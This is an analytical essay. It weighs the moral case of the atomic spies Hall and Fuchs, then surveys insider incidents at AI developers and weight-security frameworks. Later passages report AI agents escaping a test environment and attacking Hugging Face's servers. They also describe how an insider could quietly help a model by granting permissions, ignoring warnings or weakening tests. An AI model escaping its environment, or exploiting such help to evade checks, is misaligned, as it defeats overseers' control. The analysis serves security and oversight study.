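Being unable to raise concerns through official channels mostly led people on the project to do things other than spy. Szilard went over his superiors' heads, and Teller gave up. After the war, some British scientists secretly circulated a letter saying they would rebel against enforced secrecy if the government ignored them, according to Time's *Policies and Principles Crackdown*. They were threatening to break the Official Secrets Act to make the government listen, whereas Hall and Fuchs needed to hide what they were doing from the government.

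## Whether the moral argument for betrayal holds

Whether the spies did wrong depends on whether their reasons were good enough. Secrecy alone doesn't show that they did, since people who sheltered refugees from the Gestapo also kept quiet about it. The argument most likely to persuade someone with no special fondness for the Soviet Union is that an American monopoly on the bomb would have been dangerous. Theodore Hall came closest to holding this view, and his admirers have developed it for him. Dave Lindorff told FAIR that Hall expected the United States to end the war as the only country with the bomb, and decided that there had to be two so that each would stop the other from using it.

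In full, the argument has five premises:

1. A country that alone holds the bomb is likely to use it or to threaten others with it.
2. If a second country also holds the bomb, the total danger falls.
3. The Soviet Union is fit to be the second country.
4. No open means of ending the monopoly would work.
5. Someone who sees all this may break a promise of secrecy and act alone.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is more fragile than it sounds. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 33 percent sure that all five are true. We should also judge the premises by what an insider could know at the time, because an unwise decision can still turn out well by luck.

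### Whether a sole holder would use the bomb

The best support for the first premise is that in August 1945 the only country with the bomb used it on two cities, against an enemy that could not reply in kind. Hall could not have known this a year earlier, but he had some reason to expect it. By the summer of 1944 the German army was retreating and, according to The Nation, he had begun to worry that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union. General Groves had said something similar at the dinner Joseph Rotblat remembered. Lindorff believes the remark spread around Los Alamos and that Hall must have heard it, but he offers no evidence that Hall did.

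Japan was an enemy in a war that had already killed tens of millions of people, so its bombing is weak evidence that the United States would have attacked an ally. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb. A defender can still rely on the words "or to threaten", since James Byrnes did hope that the bomb would make the Soviets more manageable. Read that way, the premise is easy to accept but gives much less support for betrayal, because diplomatic pressure is a far smaller evil than nuclear war and might have been worth tolerating to keep the bomb from Stalin for a few more years. In 1944 it was reasonable to fear an actual attack, but nobody at Hall's level had evidence that anyone was planning one.

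### Whether a second holder makes the world safer

The argument for the second premise is that deterrence works because a government that expects retaliation has a strong reason to hold back. Lindorff credits deterrence with the absence of nuclear war since Nagasaki, but admits that it has always been precarious and is "not a good system".

However, a second holder is also another government that might use the bomb, on purpose or by accident. Suppose a sole holder has a 2 percent chance of using it in a given year. If two holders are equally cautious, the total danger falls only if deterrence brings each one's chance below about 1 percent. A war between two nuclear powers would also kill more people than a one-sided attack. If it killed five times as many, the yearly chance of war would have to be below 0.4 percent for expected deaths to fall. Deterrence may be that powerful. The decades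 since 1945 are consistent with it, but they include the Cuban missile crisis, and we have only one history to go by.

Timing is a bigger problem for the spies' argument. Stolen designs could not deter anyone until the Soviet Union had a working bomb and the other side knew about it, which took until 1949. Most historians estimate that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb within a few years anyway, so the spies were choosing only to speed it up. An earlier Soviet bomb wasn't clearly safer, because when a rival has only one or two bombs, the stronger country has a reason to attack before the rival builds more. Lindorff believes that American planners wanted to strike before the Soviet Union could retaliate. If he is right, early news of Soviet progress could have caused the war that Hall wanted to prevent.

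The premise also depends on the second country being a rival. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone without Britain's consent, so one other government already had a formal say in its use. That promise would not have reassured anyone who feared for the Soviet Union, and Hall is unlikely to have known about it.

### What people could know about Stalin in 1944

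The third premise is the weakest. A reader of English-language newspapers in 1944 could have known a lot about Stalin's rule. The journalist Gareth Jones reported famine in Ukraine in 1933. Between 1936 and 1938, Stalin put many of Lenin's old colleagues on public trial for far-fetched conspiracies and executed most of them. In 1937, an American commission led by the philosopher John Dewey examined the evidence from the first trials and concluded that they were frame-ups. The Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939 and annexed the Baltic states in 1940. In October 1944, three weeks before Hall met Kurnakov, the Polish rising against the Germans in Warsaw collapsed. Stalin had spent weeks refusing to let Allied planes with supplies for the Poles land on Soviet airfields.

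Physicists also had a warning in how the Soviet government treated their colleagues. Pyotr Kapitza had worked for more than a decade at Cambridge, where Alan Nunn May trained. When Kapitza visited the Soviet Union in 1934, the government would not let him leave. In 1938 the Soviet police arrested Lev Landau, one of the best theorists in the world, and held him for a year.

A young left-wing reader could find reasons to discount much of this. The New York Times's Moscow correspondent had denied that there was a famine in Ukraine. In 1943 Nazi propagandists announced that Germany had found the graves of Polish officers whom the Soviets had shot at Katyn, and Moscow blamed the Germans. That same year Warner Brothers released *Mission to Moscow*, a film that defended the trials. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many people its labour camps held. Fuchs has less of an excuse than Hall,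 because he was twenty-four when the first of the big trials opened and Hall was only ten.

But someone who gives a government an atomic bomb needs positive reasons to trust it, and being unsure how bad it is does not count as one. Hall's reasons were mostly general sympathy and the Red Army's part in the war.

Everyone who argues that giving the bomb to a second country would create deterrence relies on some judgement of that country. A defender may reply that the country need only fear retaliation, not be good, and Stalin was usually careful to avoid war with the United States. But if fitness doesn't matter, the argument justifies giving the bomb to Nazi Germany as much as to the Soviet Union, since Germany in 1944 could also have ended the American monopoly. According to Kurnakov, Hall judged that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with the bomb, and the public record did not support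 that judgement.

### Whether open means would have worked

The failures of Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard support the fourth premise. Roosevelt and Churchill ordered precautions against Bohr for suggesting early talks with the Soviet Union, so they would hardly have listened to Hall, who was nineteen. But Hall didn't know about Bohr's meetings, and he made no attempt of his own.

The best defense of Hall for not objecting openly first is that an insider who complains draws attention to himself and may lose the chance to act secretly later. Szilard's experience suggests that officials did keep lists of complainers. Even so, Hall had options between a polite complaint and a Soviet contact. He could have asked to leave, as Rotblat did. He could also have written to a senator, since Congress as a body did not know what it was paying for and Groves feared it would find out. That would have been illegal,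 but it would have put the question to people with authority over the project.

Hall could also have waited. An insider can hand over a secret later, but he cannot take it back. In October 1944 the bomb did not exist, so there was no American monopoly yet, and the public debate about controlling the weapon was less than a year away. Waiting would have meant a longer monopoly if talks on international control failed, as they did. But Hall could first have seen whether the Americans offered to share control and how Stalin behaved in Poland.

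### Breaking a promise of secrecy

Even if the first four premises were true, the spies had agreed to keep the project secret. Cécile Fabre, an Oxford philosopher, is more sympathetic to people who break such agreements than almost anyone else who has written about them. Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, argues that spying is justified only to stop violations of fundamental rights, meaning rights to the freedoms and resources people need to lead a flourishing life. She thinks treason can be legitimate for this purpose if it is necessary, effective and proportionate.

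Fabre starts from a presumption against the traitor. Officials who pass on secrets break other people's trust, violate expectations that everyone understood, and undermine institutions that they and their fellow citizens depend on. But she thinks a community loses its claim to loyalty when it commits serious wrongs, just as a promise to serve a Mafia boss isn't binding. She even argues that someone who could prevent grave violations by disclosing a secret may have a duty to disclose it, unless they would have to sacrifice too much.

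Philosophers disagree about how much it should matter that a spy belongs to the country being betrayed. Suppose an American and a Briton can each reveal an American secret to stop the United States from doing something terrible. Many people would say the American needs the stronger justification. Fabre holds that both need the same one. Parry (2024), reviewing Fabre's book *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that the American may need less, because caring about one's own people includes caring that they don't become wrongdoers. This would strengthen the moral case for Hall, an American who said he feared what his own country might do.

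However, all three positions assume that the community is doing or planning something seriously wrong, and Hall was only worried about the future. The United States did carry out a plan to bomb Japanese cities, but telling the Soviet Union did nothing to stop it. Hall kept working on the implosion bomb because, according to Lindorff, he knew that others would build it anyway and wanted to be able to give the Soviets complete information.

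Fabre also requires a would-be traitor to have good evidence that the other side will put the secret to a justified use. She thinks Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer who spied for Britain, had such evidence, and that Kim Philby had no good grounds for trusting the Soviet Union. The atomic spies' defence that they were only helping an ally weakens the claim that the Soviet Union urgently needed protection, because the closer two countries are, the less reason an insider has to think that one is about to attack the other. By Fabre's tests, Hall's case fails on evidence and probably on necessity.

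In *Punishing Disloyalty?* (2012), the law professor Youngjae Lee rejects the idea that the wrong in treason is disloyalty. Lee takes seriously the objection that national borders have no deep moral importance, and the universalist's argument that if one country is far stronger than the rest, passing its military secrets to weaker ones might reduce the imbalance and make them safer. Lee answers that citizens of a state divide power among themselves and leave decisions about force and defence to the government. A citizen who gives away military secrets takes over one of those decisions, which Lee calls "foreign relations vigilantism".

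Lee's account is a good answer to a universalist because it doesn't require anyone to put compatriots first. A citizen may believe that another country's interests matter more, and campaign for them, without doing anything wrong. On this view, Hall was wrong to decide American nuclear policy by himself, even if his policy was better than Roosevelt's. The account applies less clearly to Fuchs, because he was British and most of the secrets were American. But Lee also says that naturalised citizens and officials invite trust by applying for their positions, and Fuchs became a British subject in 1942. Soviet files show that he was already spying by then.

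Fabre objects that Lee's rule would forbid far too much, including volunteering to fight in a just foreign war that one's own government has stayed out of. That criticism is fair in marginal cases. But the design of an atomic bomb is close to a central case, and few people who believe in governments at all would leave decisions about such a weapon to whoever has access to it.

A third account connects treason to the ordinary duty to support a tolerably just state. Westeren, in *Against Treason*, argues that we need working institutions to meet our obligations to one another, for instance by keeping the peace or paying for hospitals, and that treason is wrong because it makes this harder for everybody. The argument doesn't protect a deeply unjust state, so the South Africans who plotted against apartheid did nothing that needed excusing as treason. Black Americans in 1944 could have made a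 serious case that the United States had failed them in the same way, but Hall, a white Harvard graduate, could not easily have made it for himself. Westeren allows that treason against a fairly just state may still be right, but says that the traitor then owes fellow citizens a justification, which Hall partly gave half a century later.

### Why acting alone is dangerous

The fifth premise has another weakness. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, whatever the others think, so whether it is taken depends on whoever is most enthusiastic about it. They compare this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Armstrong (2016) also explains this auction problem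 in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*.

Suppose a harmful act has a true value of −1, where anything above zero is worth doing. Nobody can see the true value, so each person estimates it with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly favours the act if the error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. Each person therefore refrains about 84 percent of the time. The chance that five people all refrain is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 percent, which leaves a 58 percent chance that at least one of them acts.

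| People able to act | Chance that at least one favours the act | Chance that at least two do | Chance that a majority do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | – | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 49% | 0.2% |

In the model, larger groups do worse when anyone can act alone, even though nobody is selfish, foolish or biased. The last column shows that the same people would almost never make the mistake if they voted.

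One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is Rotblat, who later left Los Alamos on principle. In 1939 he realised that a uranium explosion might be possible and at first resolved to tell nobody. He then decided that the risk of a German bomb was greater, and spoke to colleagues. He was acting on his own estimate of the German threat, which he later concluded was too high.

Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that people who could act alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the effect. They can pool what they know, vote, defer to existing laws, or imagine how a vote would go. They can also require a stronger case before acting. In one version of the model, where acts are as likely to be good as bad, two people who cannot communicate should each act only if they estimate the value at above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to about 1.

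Hall could have used some of these methods. Scientists talked freely inside the fence at Los Alamos, and by Martin Deutsch's account many of them discussed whether to tell the Russians about the bomb. A majority might have favoured telling the Soviet government that the project existed, but it is hard to imagine a majority favouring secretly handing over the design. Before he acted, Hall seems to have confided only in Saville Sax, who already agreed with him. When Roy Glauber later backed away, Hall put it down to timidity. As far as we know, he didn't consider that Glauber's reluctance might be a reason to doubt his own judgement.

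#### Limits of the calculation

The figures depend on independent errors, and people in the same laboratory tend to make the same ones. If half the variance in each person's error is common to the whole group, the chance that at least one of five people wrongly acts falls from 58 to about 41 percent. If the errors are identical, it falls to 16 percent. Shared errors also make voting less useful, because people who make the same mistake will vote the same wrong way. Many left-wing physicists of the 1940s had read the same books and trusted the same people, so Hall would have learned little about Stalin by polling his friends.

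The model also predicts far too many spies. If 300 people had known the most important secrets and each had had a 16 percent chance of acting, about 48 would have spied. Historians have identified only about a dozen atomic spies, and several of them never had access to those secrets. Most people who had access may have thought that spying was much worse than −1, but Glauber and Clarence Hiskey both said that the Soviets should know about the bomb and then drew back. Fear, law and habit evidently stopped many people who might otherwise have acted. Those restraints reduce the number of spies, but the people who spy despite them are still likely to be unusually confident.

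Conformity can be wrong too. Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most of the officials who could have leaked it presumably thought they shouldn't, so an imaginary vote among them would have gone against leaking. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and admit that following their principle might not have improved history overall, an admission that the blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. They reply that we may remember the successful rebels and forget the others, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting did some good. That reply is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the curse alone whether a particular insider should have acted.

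Bostrom and colleagues mention that it might be fairer to give a vote to everyone the act would affect. This is the most promising argument for Hall, since the people he wanted to protect had no say in American policy. But the voters would then also include Poles, Koreans and others who had reasons to fear a Soviet bomb.

Finally, some acts need more than one person. In the table, the chance of a mistake falls from 58 to 18 percent if two of the five have to agree. Hall needed Sax, and Fuchs needed the German exiles, but they chose helpers who already shared their views, so needing a second person did little to test their judgement.

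### Spying compared with open dissent

Philosophers often treat Ellsberg as a whistleblower, and many people admire him but condemn Hall. Both men broke the law and gave away secrets because they believed it was right. The table compares typical forms of four kinds of act, including theirs.

| Act | Openness | Recipient | Answering for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Hidden before and after | A foreign government | Tries never to be identified |
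| Whistleblowing | Disclosure becomes known, though the source may hide at first | The public, or an authority that can correct the wrong | Often gives reasons and may face trial |
| Civil disobedience | Open from the start | Fellow citizens and the government | Accepts arrest |
| Resignation | Usually open to the employer | Nobody receives secrets | Gives up the job |

Openness matters because it lets other people respond. When Ellsberg's documents appeared, the government knew what the public had learned and could dispute it, and voters could decide what to do. Nobody could correct Hall's estimate of the Soviet Union, because nobody who disagreed with him knew he had acted on it. The recipient matters because a foreign government will use a secret for its own purposes. Being willing to answer for the act is some evidence of sincerity, and it forces the person to prepare reasons that strangers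 might accept. Ellsberg gave himself up and stood trial. Hall denied everything to the FBI, and when he gave his reasons in the 1990s, he still didn't admit to any specific act.

None of this makes whistleblowing automatically right. On Lee's account, Ellsberg also made a decision that belonged to the government, although it would be odd to call him disloyal when he was trying to help his country.

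### If Hall had published the design

If Hall had sent the implosion design to newspapers worldwide in October 1944, with his name on it, he would have acted openly, favoured no government, and offered himself for arrest. By the tests in the table, he would look more like a whistleblower than a spy. He would also have been truer to a universalist ideal, since he would not have judged one state worthy of the bomb above others.

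But publishing would have been reckless. Germany and Japan were still fighting, and they would have seen the design too. Neither could have built a plutonium bomb quickly, but Hall could not have been sure of that. After the war, every government with a reactor could have used the design, so he would have needed to believe that all of them were fit to have it. Giving the design to even a second country might have added more danger than it removed, and publishing would have given it to many more.

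In 1979, the staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published an article about it. They believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues cite the case as a possible example of the unilateralist's curse, because every government that knew the secret had chosen to keep it, and the article might have helped countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa.

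The imaginary case shows that the table leaves out what the secret contains. A whistleblower normally reveals wrongdoing, which the public needs to know about in order to stop it. The shape of an explosive lens reveals no wrongdoing and mainly helps people who want to build a bomb. Fabre defends a government's right to keep some secrets because its citizens' safety may depend on them. According to the CIA's review of her book *Spying Through A Glass Darkly*, she notes that even Julian Assange of WikiLeaks would have wanted to hide the arrangements for his own protection.

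Hall could have told the world only that the United States was building an atomic bomb and hiding it from an ally. That would have warned the Soviet Union and started a public argument without giving anyone the design. It would still have been a serious crime in wartime, and it might have spurred Germany on. But it matches what he later said he had first intended, and it is much easier to defend than what he did.

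### Judging the spies themselves

A person can do the wrong thing for decent reasons, or do something that turns out well without deserving credit for it. Hall had no good evidence in 1944 that a Soviet bomb would prevent an American attack in the early 1950s, or that it would help to cause the Korean War. If it did either, that was good or bad luck, and it doesn't change how carefully he thought.

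Much can be said in mitigation. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) wrote that men like Fuchs and Nunn May risked prison "without thought of financial gain", and this seems right, although both accepted small sums. Hall risked execution. He was nineteen, had grown up when communists were among the loudest opponents of fascism, and was working on a weapon that frightened much older people. These facts are reasons to judge him less harshly, but people have also risked their lives for terrible causes, and none of this makes his judgement of Stalin any better.

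Fuchs deserves less leniency. He was older, he had seen party discipline from the inside, and he kept spying after the wartime alliance ended. He also deceived his friends for years, which Fabre treats as a separate wrong from betraying a state. Long habits of secrecy and lying can corrupt the people who practise them, according to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Fuchs's description of his divided mind fits that warning, since he had arranged his life so that his affection for his colleagues could not interfere with spying on them. Nunn May's motives are too obscure for a confident verdict, but he waited for an invitation, which suggests that he did not see the safety of mankind as an urgent reason to act.

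We should also judge the act separately from the person when someone kept the secret. Glauber was right not to help Hall. But if he held back only because he was frightened, he deserves little praise, and less than someone like Szilard, who shared many of the same fears and took his objections as far up the government as he could.

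## What is recorded about insiders at AI developers

An AI developer's most closely guarded secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. But the employees who have got into trouble since 2022 mostly took or disclosed other things, such as files about computing hardware, internal documents and a chatbot's conversations. Some wanted to start a business, and others acted for a cause, mostly under their own names.

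The table sorts the best-documented cases. Its account of Ding's motive comes from the evidence at his trial, and its account of the Mistral leaker's motive comes from the company's chief executive. The others described their own motives.

| Person | Motive | Act | Recipient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Business | Copied files on Google's AI computing systems | Meant for two Chinese companies, one of them his own | Trade-secret conviction stands; espionage convictions overturned |
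| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI engineer | Unknown | Allegedly hid a recorder in a meeting room | Unknown | Fired and charged; released on bond |
| Unnamed employee of a customer of Mistral | Enthusiasm | Leaked a model's weights | The public | No known penalty |
| Blake Lemoine, Google engineer | Belief that a model was sentient | Published conversations with it | The public | Fired |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI researcher | Concern about safety and security | Shared a planning document | Outside researchers | Fired |
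| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI safety staff | Concern about safety | Disputed handling of company information | For Korbak, an outside evaluator | Fired |

### Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019. In 2022, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, he began copying files about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. He uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). According to the March 2024 indictment, he avoided notice by pasting material into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

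Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence for this was insufficient and threw out all seven espionage convictions, but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google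 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government. In it he said he planned to help China build internationally competitive computing power. Applicants for government money usually describe their plans as good for the country, so this is weak evidence that he was acting for China rather than for his company.

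The State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions in October on Ding's company and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up investor. Ding was appealing his conviction by then, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. China Money Network described him as convicted of economic espionage two months after the judge overturned those convictions.

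### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), security footage showed Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, near the room about six times that month, though he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He had also used an office software tool to look up building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. Before his arrest on 9 October, he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder unattended in another room.

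He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and the criminal complaint gives no reason why he wanted the recordings. Prosecutors later alleged that a Saudi military official had bought business-class tickets to Saudi Arabia for the engineer's wife and infant son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). They also said he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. A judge accepted that he might flee and ordered him held without bail (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). By 25 November he was out on bond, and his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

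If the allegations are true, this is the closest of the recent cases to ordinary espionage. The Saudi contacts suggest a possible recipient but don't prove that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

### Leaks of model weights

The clearest case of a person with authorised access leaking weights involved a customer's employee. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a capable model called "Miqu" online. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked copy was a compressed version of an old model, which Mistral had marked to make copies traceable. The leak probably did Mistral little harm, but the company could not take the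 weights back once others had downloaded them.

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. The leaker was probably one of the approved researchers or someone close to one, but nobody has publicly identified them.

In April 2026 a group gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had offered to only about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through an outside vendor's systems. A security executive whom Fortune interviewed thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably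 had access. But the group could only use the model on someone else's computers, and Anthropic could cut off that access.

No developer has publicly confirmed that one of its own employees leaked the weights of a leading model.

### Blake Lemoine

Lemoine worked on responsible AI at Google, where he tested a chatbot system called LaMDA for hate speech. After months of conversations with it about its rights and its professed fear of being switched off, he decided that it was sentient, meaning that it could have experiences. In April 2022 he sent executives a document making that case. The executives looked into his claims and rejected them, Nitasha Tiku reported in The Washington Post that June. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. He then published an edited transcript of the conversations under his own name, and Google fired him in July.

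Lemoine also told Tiku that he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. As he understood the situation, he was trying to help an AI system against its developer's wishes. But he argued his case first inside Google and then in public, so Google knew what he was doing and could respond. He did not release the weights or give the system any new abilities. Most researchers thought he was wrong about LaMDA, which was trained to continue conversations in a human-sounding way. His case shows that an employee can become convinced that a model deserves protection even when nearly all of his colleagues disagree.

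### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of a serious incident that July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

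OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

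The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts of their own. Their cases differ more than the joint letter might suggest:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the company was still writing its rules while the investigation was under way, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
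- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The letter says he took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

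They also denied being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, pointing out that the article had undermined their own work on agreements between companies. This is a fair point, but it doesn't prove who the source was.

The public dispute is mainly about what Korbak could tell an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. Neither side describes it as espionage, and nobody has publicly accused the three of helping a rival company or a foreign government. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information or risking a lawsuit. But until it names the violations, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke clear rules or whether the company began enforcing rules it had left vague. The letter asks OpenAI to state exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help in either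 case.

Aschenbrenner had described a similar dispute in 2024. By his account, OpenAI fired him for sharing a planning document on safety with outside researchers, after he had warned the board that the company's security was too weak. He also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. The blogger thezvi stressed in *OpenAI #8* that this was only one side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

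Most employees who have worried about the pace of AI development have said so in safer ways. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

### Whether anyone has secretly helped an AI system

No public case shows an employee secretly helping an AI system against its developer. Lemoine comes closest, but he acted openly. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models acted against their developer's wishes, but *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the attack as autonomous, and no public account says that an employee helped them.

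How much the absence of known cases tells us depends on how likely a case would be to become public. If twenty cases had happened and each had a one in ten chance of being known by now, there would still be a 12 percent chance that we had heard of none (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). If five had happened and each had an even chance of being known, that chance would be about 3 percent. So the absence of known cases makes it unlikely that such help is both common and easy to notice, but it is only weak evidence against a few quiet incidents.

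The chance of discovering an insider who helps a model may well be low. Ding copied documents for almost a year before anyone at Google noticed, and he left behind files that investigators could find. An employee who wanted to help a model could grant it an unnecessary permission, ignore a warning or weaken a test, and each of these would look like an ordinary mistake. A company that discovered the truth might dismiss the person without saying why. Models have also only recently become able to do much with such help, so insiders have had little time to offer it.

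### Technologists who favour AI succession

Some prominent people in the field have argued that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, a view called successionism. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that the change was inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start the pro-technology movement called effective accelerationism, wrote with others in 2022 that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological forms of intelligence.

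Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page, in an argument with Elon Musk, defended digital life as a natural and desirable next step and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans. This account is second-hand, and Musk, who has often repeated it, is a business rival of Google.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues for building a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. In June 2025 he held a meeting on the idea in San Francisco for AI researchers and philosophers. Some attendees must have come out of curiosity or to disagree, so the guest list is weak evidence of how many people at AI developers share his view. Faggella also wants governments to slow the race to build such systems until people know what would make a successor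 worthy.

None of these statements calls on employees to steal weights or deceive their employers. An employee who wants AI to surpass humanity can usually work towards that by doing the job well, because the developer is already trying to build more capable systems. Such an employee would have a reason to act secretly only if the company restrained, delayed or deleted a system that he or she thought should be free. No one in the table is known to have acted for this reason. Lemoine wanted Google to treat LaMDA as a person, which doesn't require believing that AI should replace people.

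### Security levels and the insiders they leave out

Many discussions of AI security use a scale of five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Each level describes protection that would probably stop attackers of a given strength from stealing weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
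|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

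A developer therefore needs SL3 security against a disgruntled employee acting alone, and SL4 or SL5 if a state recruits that employee and supplies tools and instructions. RAND's team judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. To guard against insiders, the team recommended keeping weights on a few closely watched systems, reducing the number of people with access, and setting up a programme to detect insider threats.

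Anthropic has been unusually specific about insiders. In May 2025 it activated a set of protections called ASL-3, aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without a state behind them. Two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a thief can send out only ten megabits a second without setting off an alarm, copying the weights would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. A limit like this does not protect a training method that fits on one page.

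Days before activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders" from the threats those protections had to stop. The second group included people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that this might describe many of the company's technical staff. Anthropic was being honest about how hard it is to stop people who need access to do their jobs, but the exclusion also meant it did not promise to stop the employees best placed to take the weights.

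Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. One of its goals was to keep central records of important development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Such a search might catch an employee who was quietly helping a model, but it depends on the AI doing the search being trustworthy.

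Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability a model might have. The levels range from SL2 for help with certain weapons to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Protection against a lone disgruntled employee starts at SL3, so models at SL2 need not have it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists access controls and monitoring for its more dangerous models but doesn't tie them to RAND's scale.

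RAND's levels measure only how well a developer protects its weights. Ding took information about hardware and software, Lemoine published conversations, and Alfozan is accused of trying to record meetings, so a developer could reach a high level and still have all three problems.

### Whistleblower protections

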